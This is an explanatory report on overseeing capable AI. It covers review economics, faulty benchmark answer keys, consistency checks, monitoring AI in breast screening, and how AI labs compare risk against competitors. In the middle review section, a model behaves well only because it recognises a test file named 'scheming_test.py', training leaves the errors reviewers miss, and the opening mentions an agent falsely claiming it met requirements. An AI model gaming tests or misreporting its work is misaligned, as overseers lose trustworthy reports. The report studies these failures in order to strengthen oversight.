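This may be partly because the display showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. With 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. But other designers could easily make the same mistake, because the agent's own account of its work is the easiest material to summarize.

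### What people add to the AI's judgment

A reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for this benefit on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. They collected answers from more than 420 members of the public and from GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

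The AI answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, and the majority of human raters was right on 49.9%. The best method of combining them used the human answer when the AI's confidence was low, and it got 69.3% right. That is a gain of about four questions, and the study was much too small to distinguish it from chance.

On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe could in principle have scored higher, about 78%. But it was hard to know when to believe the people, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

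The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the AI was least sure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help mostly led people to adopt correct answers that the AI already had.

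People are still worth keeping involved because they were better than the AI at noticing manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, though the AI was better at technical threats. Specialists would probably catch more than members of the public did, but a model stronger than GPT-5-mini would leave them fewer errors to catch.

### Why review gets harder as AI improves

Errors become rarer as a system improves, and this by itself makes them more expensive to find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI gets better. Suppose that checking one piece of work carefully costs $10. If one piece in 20 is wrong, finding an error costs at least $200 on average. If one in 2,000 is wrong, it costs at least $20,000. A reviewer who approves everything without looking will then be right 1,999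 times out of 2,000, and the employer will have trouble telling that reviewer from a diligent one.

Stopping the checks may be sensible if an error costs less than $20,000, but not if the rare error could shut down a hospital's computers.

One remedy is to plant errors. Airport security software, for instance, shows screeners fake weapons in X-ray images, which keeps them alert and measures how many they miss. The same could work for code, but somebody has to invent the errors, and they are useful only if they resemble the ones the AI makes.

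The amount of work is a separate problem. A theoretical model in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the number of items by the time each one needs, then compares the result with the time reviewers have. Once the work exceeds the time available, reviewers must skip items or rush them. Naito cites patent examiners as evidence. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

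Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the work keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff delays it by 2.6 years. If AI tools increased reviewers' speed as fast as the work grew, reviewers could keep up, but they would then depend on a second AI that might miss the same problems as the first.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to see. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Developers train models partly on human approval. Reviewers mark down the errors they notice, so the model learns to avoid those. It isn't corrected for errors that reviewers overlook, and may even be rewarded for them.

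Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, 800 obvious and 200 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

| | Total errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 740 | 260 |
| After training | 280 | 92 | 188 |

The reviewers see an eightfold improvement, because the errors they catch fall from 740 to 92, but the errors they miss fall by only 28%.

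Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, as KataGo did with its rings of stones. In their example, an agent writes a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model can read the name and behave well during the test. The mistake takes a few seconds to fix, but a reviewer checking the test's logic might well not look at the file name.

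Bowkis and colleagues argue this without testing it experimentally, and they accept that many errors in current models' work are still relatively easy to catch. They also point out that in most fields later work corrects errors that reviewers missed. For example, if a billing program ignores refunds, customers will soon complain. Review matters most where the first visible sign of an error would be serious harm.

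### When the answer key is wrong

A tester can avoid relying on a reviewer's vigilance by preparing the right answers in advance. In most AI benchmarks, experts write the answers, or tests that a correct program must pass, and a computer does the marking. But experts also make mistakes when they write these answers and tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that human developers had screened for fairness. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

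Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. When a model that is right 60% of the time disagrees with the key, the model is right in only about one case in 14. For a model that is right 99% of the time, that rises to about five cases in six. Most of the answers marked wrong are then the test writers' mistakes rather than the model's, and a model can score 100% only by reproducing those mistakes.

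Some questions also have no single right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took questions from a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, including one about comparing shipping prices. The official answer is for a non-residential address, because checking the price for a residential one takes an extra click. An agent that assumed a home delivery would get a different price and be marked wrong.

### Consistency checks

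Even when nobody knows the right answer, it may be possible to show that a system has contradicted itself. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They write a check as a rule about a model *f* and a set of related questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

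if *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) then *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

*P* is a relation between the questions, such as "the second event must happen before the first can". *Q* is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers, such as "the second probability is at least as high as the first". A person must be able to verify both relations, but doesn't need to know any of the answers.

Chess is a clean test case because programs play far better than the people checking them. Rotating the board by 90 degrees usually changes the game, since pawns move in only one direction. But if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, the rotated position is equivalent to the original, so a program should give both the same value.

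Suppose it gives White an 80% chance of winning in the original position and 20% after the rotation. The true chance is the same in both positions. If that chance is 50%, each estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points, and if it is anything else, one estimate is wrong by more. In general, when two answers should be equal but differ by *d*, at least one is wrong by *d*/2 or more. A beginner can work this out without knowing who is winning.

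Fluri and colleagues ran this check on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. In the examples they show, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points, so at least one of the two estimates was off by more than 34. Such failures were rare. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 random positions (0.09%). Searching deliberately for contradictions found up to nine times as many as choosing positions at random.

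Another check compares Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning before and after its recommended move is played. The two estimates should be about equal. In one position from a master-level game, the estimate for Black fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

The researchers also tested language models, although their 2023 results are no guide to current ones. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. GPT-4 often gave inconsistent forecasts when they reworded a question or asked for the chance that the event would not happen. When they prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains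 a model to pass one check can't assume that it has become more consistent in general.

The same approach can catch bugs in code. Adding a charge and an equal refund to any account should leave the balance unchanged, whatever the correct balance is. A computer could test this on thousands of accounts, which would expose the billing bug that reviewers could miss. Somebody still has to think of the rule, which many of the reviewers failed to do, but they only have to think of it once, and a computer can then apply it as many times as needed.

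A system can also be consistent and wrong. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these checks. Two copies of a coding agent might both leave out refunds and so agree on every balance. Consistency checks only set a minimum number of errors. If 2% of separate pairs of answers are contradictory, at least 1% of the answers are wrong, but the true figure could be much higher. Passing these checks is therefore only weak evidence that a system is safe, though failing them is a good reason to reject it for important work.

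### Judging ability from solved tasks

Developers also need to know how capable a new model is, because their safety policies require stronger safeguards for more capable models. Benchmarks stop helping with this once every leading model gets nearly everything right. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separated the best models. They left human performance out of their definition of saturation because good human baselines are often missing, and because a benchmark can still separate models after all of them have passed the human score.

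When models reach top scores on a test, the usual remedy is to write a harder one, but this takes time and money. Even METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete is now limited by the tasks it uses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to get more information from the old tests. Two models may solve the same problem, one directly and the other after several false starts. Their transcripts, which record their reasoning and tool use, may show which model is more capable even though both got full marks.

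The researchers tested this on past models whose abilities they could measure. They took the problems that the three best older models had all solved and set the harder ones aside. An AI judge then compared transcripts from newer and older models, but only those with correct solutions. The researchers used the older models' known abilities as a scale to convert these comparisons into a predicted ability for each newer model. They then checked each prediction against the model's results on the harder problems.

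Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, comparing transcripts gave an average squared error of 0.26. Assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one gave 1.37, an error 5.3 times as large. That ratio overstates the improvement because squaring exaggerates large errors. Without squaring, the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. When each field was taken separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

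It is useful to have in those fields because many of the worries about AI agents concern them. The method also worked on coding for six commercial models whose developers hide the models' reasoning, though hiding it generally made predictions worse.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and write out long chains of thought before they answer. When the researchers applied it to mathematics, using only older models as the scale, the average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The judge had learned to recognize ability in the older models, and the reasoning models worked differently. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37.

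All five predictions were too low, so a company that relied on them to decide when to strengthen its safeguards would have acted too late, just as models made an unusually large jump. Only results on harder problems revealed the mistake. Comparing transcripts can make an old benchmark useful for longer, but developers still need new benchmarks, especially when they change how they build their models.

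## AI in breast screening: tracking results when no one reads without it

If an AI misses a cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the cancer is usually found later, even if nobody suspected a mistake at the time. A screening programme can therefore judge its AI by what happens to the women afterwards, without needing a reviewer who is better than the AI or an answer key written in advance.

The evidence is strongest while radiologists still read some women's scans without AI, because those results can be compared with results from scans read with it. A large Swedish trial, whose main result appeared in January 2026, made this comparison. A programme that uses AI for everyone has no comparison group, so it needs another way to check whether the AI still works.

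### Sweden's randomised trial

Screening programmes in Sweden, Norway and Britain have two specialists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to reading with AI or to a comparison arm with double reading and no AI. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

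The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate along with sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared). The detection rates in the table come from an earlier MASAI analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

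| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. But the trial had only about 175 interval cancers, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did. If both groups had had the same rate, the range would have extended to an increase of about 34%, and the AI would have failed the test.

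Because the trial had a comparison arm, it provides much better evidence than a before-and-after study. Both groups were screened in the same months on the same type of machine, so a change in the population or the equipment would have affected both alike. The human-parity criterion is most useful in a trial like this, which compares what happened to patients and doesn't rely on radiologists to judge the AI. Still, the trial covered one AI system, one type of machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

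The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the woman. If screening with AI had found the same extra cancers without reducing interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen two thirds as much, to about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up between rounds. Many of the rest may be cancers that the next round would have caught at a later stage, but some may be harmless. The European expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer would probably be small and confined too, so results from the next screening round will be better evidence.

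### Outcomes that do not depend on a reader

A woman with an interval cancer typically notices a symptom, and a pathologist then finds cancer cells in a tissue sample. Neither event depends on how anyone read her mammogram. If the AI and the radiologists miss the same kinds of cancer, those cancers still enter the count, but an audit comparing the AI's readings with a radiologist's would not reveal the problem.

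Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led MASAI, calls the interval-cancer rate a very good measure of how effective screening is. Researchers use it as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

The interval-cancer rate is an insensitive measure of reading quality because many interval cancers are not mistakes. Some grow after the scan, and others don't show up on a mammogram at all. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers were misses that a reader could have caught. A modest rise in the total can therefore mean that reading has become much worse. Suppose the interval-cancer rate is 1.8 per 1,000 and 25% of those cancers, or 0.45 per 1,000, are misses. If the total rises by 20%, or 0.36 per 1,000,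 and misses account for the whole increase, the number of misses has gone up by 80%.

Deciding whether an individual missed cancer was a mistake requires human readers to look again at the earlier mammogram and judge whether the cancer was visible. This works badly for an AI that can detect cancers they can't. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a study of past scans from one Scottish screening service, found that a commercial AI called Mia would have recalled 15 of 56 women with interval cancers whose earlier scans had looked clear to human reviewers. That is about twice as many as its overall recall rate would produce by chance. If a later version of Mia lost this ability, reviewers would classify the cancers it missed as invisible, but the total count of interval cancers would still include them.

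A missed cancer may cause no symptoms before the woman's next screening, when it is larger or has spread, so the interval-cancer count leaves it out. Programmes can detect some of these misses by counting advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened, whether screening found them or the women did. Finding extra harmless cancers doesn't improve this figure, since they never become advanced. It does improve the share of cancers that doctors find early, which makes that share a poor measure. *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations* (Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues, 1987) reported that advanced cancers and deaths from breast cancer fell together in an older Swedish trial comparing screening with no screening. In MASAI, the AI group had 38 interval cancers that were over two centimetres or more advanced, against 48 in the comparison arm.

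### How a fault can go unnoticed

A programme can most quickly measure the share of women it recalls for further tests and the number of cancers those tests find. But only recalled women get a definitive diagnosis. If the AI gives a low score to the scan of a woman who has cancer and the radiologist agrees, she doesn't get a biopsy, and her record looks the same as a healthy woman's until she develops symptoms.

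An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even when nobody has changed the AI. In the Scottish study, researchers ran Mia on 55,916 past screens and found that its recall rate jumped when the service updated the software on its mammography machines. With one fixed threshold, Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month before the update and between 24% and 39% after it. The human readers did about as well after the update as before.

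A tripling of recalls is easy to notice. A change that lowered the AI's scores instead would have reduced recalls, and a busy programme might have welcomed that as fewer false alarms. Google's mammography AI also needed new thresholds when researchers ran it alongside normal screening at 12 British sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

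Interval cancers would eventually reveal a harmful drop in the AI's scores, but they take years to accumulate. The MASAI trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results just over three years later. It had used version 1.7 of Transpara, and by the time of publication version 2.1 had been available to clinics for 13 months. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes faster updates to another mammography AI, which its developer changed in the ninth and fifteenth months of monitoring. If a programme had waited two years for interval cancers to assess a version of that AI, the developer would have replaced the version before the results were known, possibly twice.

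### Comparing with past rates

The cheapest approach is to compare the interval-cancer rate with the rate before the programme introduced AI. England already has much of the system this needs, since the official guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), tells services how to report and monitor these cancers.

Suppose the old rate was 1.8 per 1,000 screens, close to the rate in MASAI's comparison arm, and the programme wants to detect a 20% rise, to 2.16. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. Write *p*₀ for the old rate (0.0018) and *p*₁ for the higher one (0.00216). If the programme treats the old rate as known exactly, the number of screens it needs is

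*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² ≈ 91,000

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. In 91,000 screens, the programme expects about 164 interval cancers, with a standard deviation of 13. It raises the alarm at 186, which the count would reach by chance about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the rate has risen to 2.16 per 1,000 screens, the programme expects 197 cancers, and the count will reach 186 about 80% of the time.

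If radiologists read another group of women without AI over the same period, both rates are uncertain, and each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² ≈ 189,000

That makes about 377,000 screens in total, about four times as many as the 91,000-screen test. The smaller test needs fewer screens because it assumes that the old rate would still apply if the programme had never adopted AI. The next table shows what happens to the smaller test when that assumption is wrong.

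| Interval cancers per 1,000 that the programme would have today without AI | Effect of the AI | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | none | 5% |
| 1.8 | 20% more | 80% |
| 2.0 | none | 42% |
| 1.6 | 20% more | 22% |

In the third row, the programme may blame a harmless AI for a change in the population, and in the last row it will probably keep a harmful one. No woman has to give up anything for this test, so it raises few ethical problems while it runs. But a wrong conclusion would affect everyone the programme screens.

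Tabár and colleagues found that among women over 50, few interval cancers appeared in the first two years after a screen. In the third year, the rate rose to nearly half the cancer rate in unscreened women. Women in their forties had much higher interval cancer rates from the start. A programme that invites younger women or lengthens the gap between screens will therefore have more interval cancers, however good its AI is.

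The old rate may be uncertain too. MASAI's comparison arm had about 53,000 women, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate ran from 1.42 to 2.15 per 1,000, which includes a rate 20% higher than the one measured. A single service would also struggle to collect enough screens. At the pace of the Scottish dataset, reaching 91,000 would take almost five years.

### Reading a random sample without AI

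A programme can avoid relying on old rates by continuing to have two radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI, but if the sample is too small, detecting a difference takes many years. Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year. If its radiologists read 2% of scans without AI, they would need about 18 years to detect the 20% difference in the example. If they read 10%, they would need about four years, plus two more for the last interval cancers to appear.

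The women in the sample might also get worse care. Four years of a 10% sample comes to about 97,000 women. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, as in MASAI, radiologists reading these women's scans without it would find about 136 fewer cancers at screening. The next round would find many of them, but it's hard to ask women to accept this for the sake of monitoring. Radiologists who seldom read without AI may also get worse at doing so, which would make the AI look better by comparison even if it hadn't improved.

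Radiologists could instead read the sample without AI first, and the programme could then run the AI and follow up anything that either had found. The only harm to those women would be extra false alarms, and the programme would learn which cancers the AI would have missed. But this would take more reading time and wouldn't reveal cancers that both missed. The programme also couldn't compare interval-cancer rates, because everyone in the sample would have had both readings.

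Britain can still justify a full comparison arm, because double reading without AI is its normal care. Its EDITH trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, as ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025) sets out. Each clinic day is assigned at random to one of three methods:

- two specialists read the scans without AI
- AI looks for cancers after a specialist has read the scan
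- AI first sorts scans into those that need one specialist and those that need two.

Women are included unless they opt out. Recruitment has begun at Cambridge, the first site, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

With about 220,000 women in each group, EDITH is bigger than the example requires. But its main analysis will compare cancers found and women recalled, before data on interval cancers are available. Counting interval cancers takes more than three years of follow-up, so the final results can't be ready before late 2031 if recruitment lasts until November 2028 as planned. The government may have to decide on a national rollout using detection rates alone, which would count harmless cancers as successes. EDITH also aims to develop a method for monitoring that rollout, when there may no longer be a group screened without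 AI.

### Staggered introduction and comparing versions

Programmes can also get a temporary comparison group by introducing AI at different centres in random order and using the centres still waiting to track results without it. A programme of Norway's size would have to delay AI at half its centres for about a year and a half to reach 189,000 women in each group, and longer if the centres differed much. Women at the later centres would wait for something that may help them. The comparison also ends when the last centre switches, so it can't detect a fault that develops afterwards.

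The same method could work for software updates, with half the centres keeping the old version for a while, and nobody would have to read without AI. But if the two versions share a fault, they will miss the same cancers and the comparison will show no difference. It is also hard to defend keeping women for long on a version that the programme expects to be worse.

Running both versions on stored scans is faster and puts no patient at risk. Larsen and colleagues did this with Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, using 117,709 examinations from two Norwegian centres. They looked at how often each version gave the top risk score of 10:

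| Group | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version of Transpara was clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but no better at recognising interval cancers, which they had missed or could not have seen. It raised the scores of 23 of the 200 interval cancers to 10 and lowered 24 others from 10. It also gave high scores to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled. One plausible explanation is that the update made Transpara agree more with radiologists, whether or not they were right. In a test that used only cancers found at screening, this greater agreement would have looked like progress.

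Larsen and colleagues suggest that the version they tested may be close to the limit of what an AI can find in these images, because many interval cancers may not be visible in them. If so, the lack of improvement isn't a fault, but it means detection rates from a stored-scan test are a poor guide to how many interval cancers an update will prevent. Such tests also use old scans, so they can't show how well a new version will work on images from a new machine.

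### Running charts

A programme that waits for a fixed number of screens before checking its results may learn of a fault long after the evidence has become strong. Checking the total every month with the same 5% test doesn't solve this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the twelve tests in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart allows repeated checking. Each month, the programme adds the number of new interval cancers to a running score and subtracts a fixed number. The score never falls below zero, and reaching a set limit triggers an alert.

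With 250,000 screens a year and a rate of 1.8 per 1,000, a programme would expect 37.5 interval cancers a month. At 2.16, it would expect 45. It could subtract 41, a number between the two:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this month's cases − 41)

The score tends to fall back to zero at the normal rate and rises by about four a month at the higher rate. With a limit of 18, a standard approximation predicts a false alarm about once every ten years, and an alarm about five months after a 20% jump in monthly cases.

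The monthly number of interval cancers would rise gradually after a faulty update. If the update arrived in January, most of the interval cancers diagnosed that spring would be in women screened before it, and the full effect would take two years to build up. The alarm would probably come more than a year after the update. In a programme of this size, each year of screening with the fault would lead to about 90 extra interval cancers.

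Running charts need few resources, but they signal a problem only after women have been harmed. They also depend on the expected rate, so they have the same weakness as a comparison with the past. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) usefully demonstrates CUSUM charts of AI performance, but it uses existing collections of mammograms and so avoids the wait for new diagnoses that live monitoring would involve.

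A programme can get earlier warnings from charts of recall rates, AI scores and image characteristics. One tool in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) combines several such signals and needs confirmed diagnoses only for an initial reference period. A chart of Mia's recalls would have caught the Scottish problem within a month or so. But *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that images can change without making the AI worse, so these signals are best for deciding when to investigate. Interval and advanced cancers show whether patients were harmed.

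The programme should also decide in advance what to do after an alarm. Going back to the previous version of the AI would often be more sensible than switching it off, if the supplier still supports that version. The AI may still be better than two radiologists, and a hospital that has reorganised around it may no longer have enough radiologists to read without it.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

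*ESR Essentials*, written by European breast-imaging specialists, calls rigorous monitoring mandatory for any use of AI in screening. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, reached a similar conclusion from its trial programme for medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* finds that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately represent performance in real use.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises departments to compare the AI's output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and to watch especially closely after a change to the AI or the scanners. Since October 2024, British regulations have also required providers to record which version of such software they use and when they installed it, information needed to link a rise in interval cancers to an update.

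The College also recommends tracking how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. This is quick and may reveal a sudden fault, but it becomes less informative as the AI improves, because a larger share of the disagreements will come from radiologists' mistakes. If radiologists see the AI's score before they decide, they may also go along with its errors.

The College leaves the amount of monitoring to each department, depending on the device. That is reasonable for spotting a broken scanner connection, but one department has far too few interval cancers to detect a 20% rise. The College encourages departments to share their audits, which is essential for detecting a rise of that size. A national programme that pooled its cases by software version could detect it in months, while a single hospital would take years.

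### Fields with nothing comparable to count

Breast screening is unusually easy to monitor. A missed cancer usually produces symptoms, and a registry records the diagnosis. The programme also keeps count of the women it screens and can trace each cancer back to a scan. By contrast, US robotaxi companies don't have to report their mileage, and OpenAI took weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

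Even in medicine, many uses of AI have no equivalent of an interval cancer. Suppose an AI warns that a hospital patient is about to deteriorate, doctors treat the patient, and the patient stays well. The warning may have saved the patient's life or been a false alarm, and the outcome is the same either way. A hospital could compare wards with and without the AI, but only until every ward uses it. After that, it has only the outcomes of individual patients, and those can't show which warnings were right.

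When an AI misses a cancer in breast screening, a later diagnosis can reveal the mistake, but hiring has no equivalent. If an AI rejects a good candidate, that person goes to work somewhere else and the employer never finds out. The employer could hire a few rejected candidates at random to see how they do, although this would be expensive. Even a similar test wouldn't help much with legal or strategic advice, because a company's results also depend on luck, and experts may still disagree years later about whether the advice was good.

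## Safety policies that compare a new model with other AI models

It may be possible to tell whether a system is riskier than what people used before, even when nobody can count its errors. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI compare risk this way when deciding which safeguards a new model needs. They worry mainly about catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, which are too rare for anyone to calculate a useful rate. So they often estimate a model's marginal risk instead, which is the risk it adds to what already exists.

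### Four baselines

As a formula, marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = *R*(new) − *R*(baseline)

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of amateurs trying to make a weapon would succeed 6% of the time with a new model's help.

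| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a human expert | 10% | −4 points |
| Tools available in 2023 | 1% | +5 points |
| The company's previous model | 4% | +2 points |
| A competitor's current model | 6% | 0 |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. It even passes the comparison with a human expert, although few amateurs could find an expert willing to help them.

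A single company may use several baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The policy also gives an example of a baseline, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under the weapons threshold, matching a human expert is a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas under the human-parity criterion it is a reason to consider a model safe enough.

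Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies on the company's earlier models. Experience with them is one of its four arguments that current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) that nobody has noticed. This experience is reasonable evidence if new models resemble old ones, but the report lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation. One sudden change came with the first reasoning models, which the transcript-comparison method badly underestimated even though it had worked on ordinary language models.

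### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most detailed rule. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

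Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust its security levels for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Under their February 2025 frameworks, Microsoft and Amazon consider what a model adds to existing tools. Microsoft counts models that anyone can download among those tools, and Amazon's wording might include them too.

Meta's framework, from the same month, counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this rule would count neither of two equally dangerous models as a critical risk, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

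Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed weaker safeguards only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 the company could consider lowering them if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The July 2026 text drops both that clause and the broader promise it qualified, which was to bring the absolute risk of Anthropic's models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the company had also committed to pause. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it has abandoned its unilateral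 commitments to slow or stop.

Anthropic's new policy makes its comparisons with other developers more visible. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how that affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

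Under Anthropic's policy, no level of absolute risk automatically stops development. Its firm commitments to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research, and only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries people most, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

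### Does a second risky model add anything?

Companies defend these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use someone else's model. That depends on how attackers behave. Suppose two companies each receive 100 requests for help with a weapon. One blocks 99% of them and the other blocks 50%, so 51 get through in total. If the stricter company starts blocking only 51%, it still blocks more than its competitor, but the total that get through rises to 99.

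If all 200 people had known about the weaker model and could easily have switched to it, about 100 requests would have got through either way, so the stricter company's safeguards would have made little difference. Williams and colleagues doubt that this condition usually holds. Attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, or may find it hard to run. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

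A company making this comparison also has to know what its competitor's model can do and what safeguards it has, which is hard from outside. Even a company's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also has an incentive to underestimate its competitor's.

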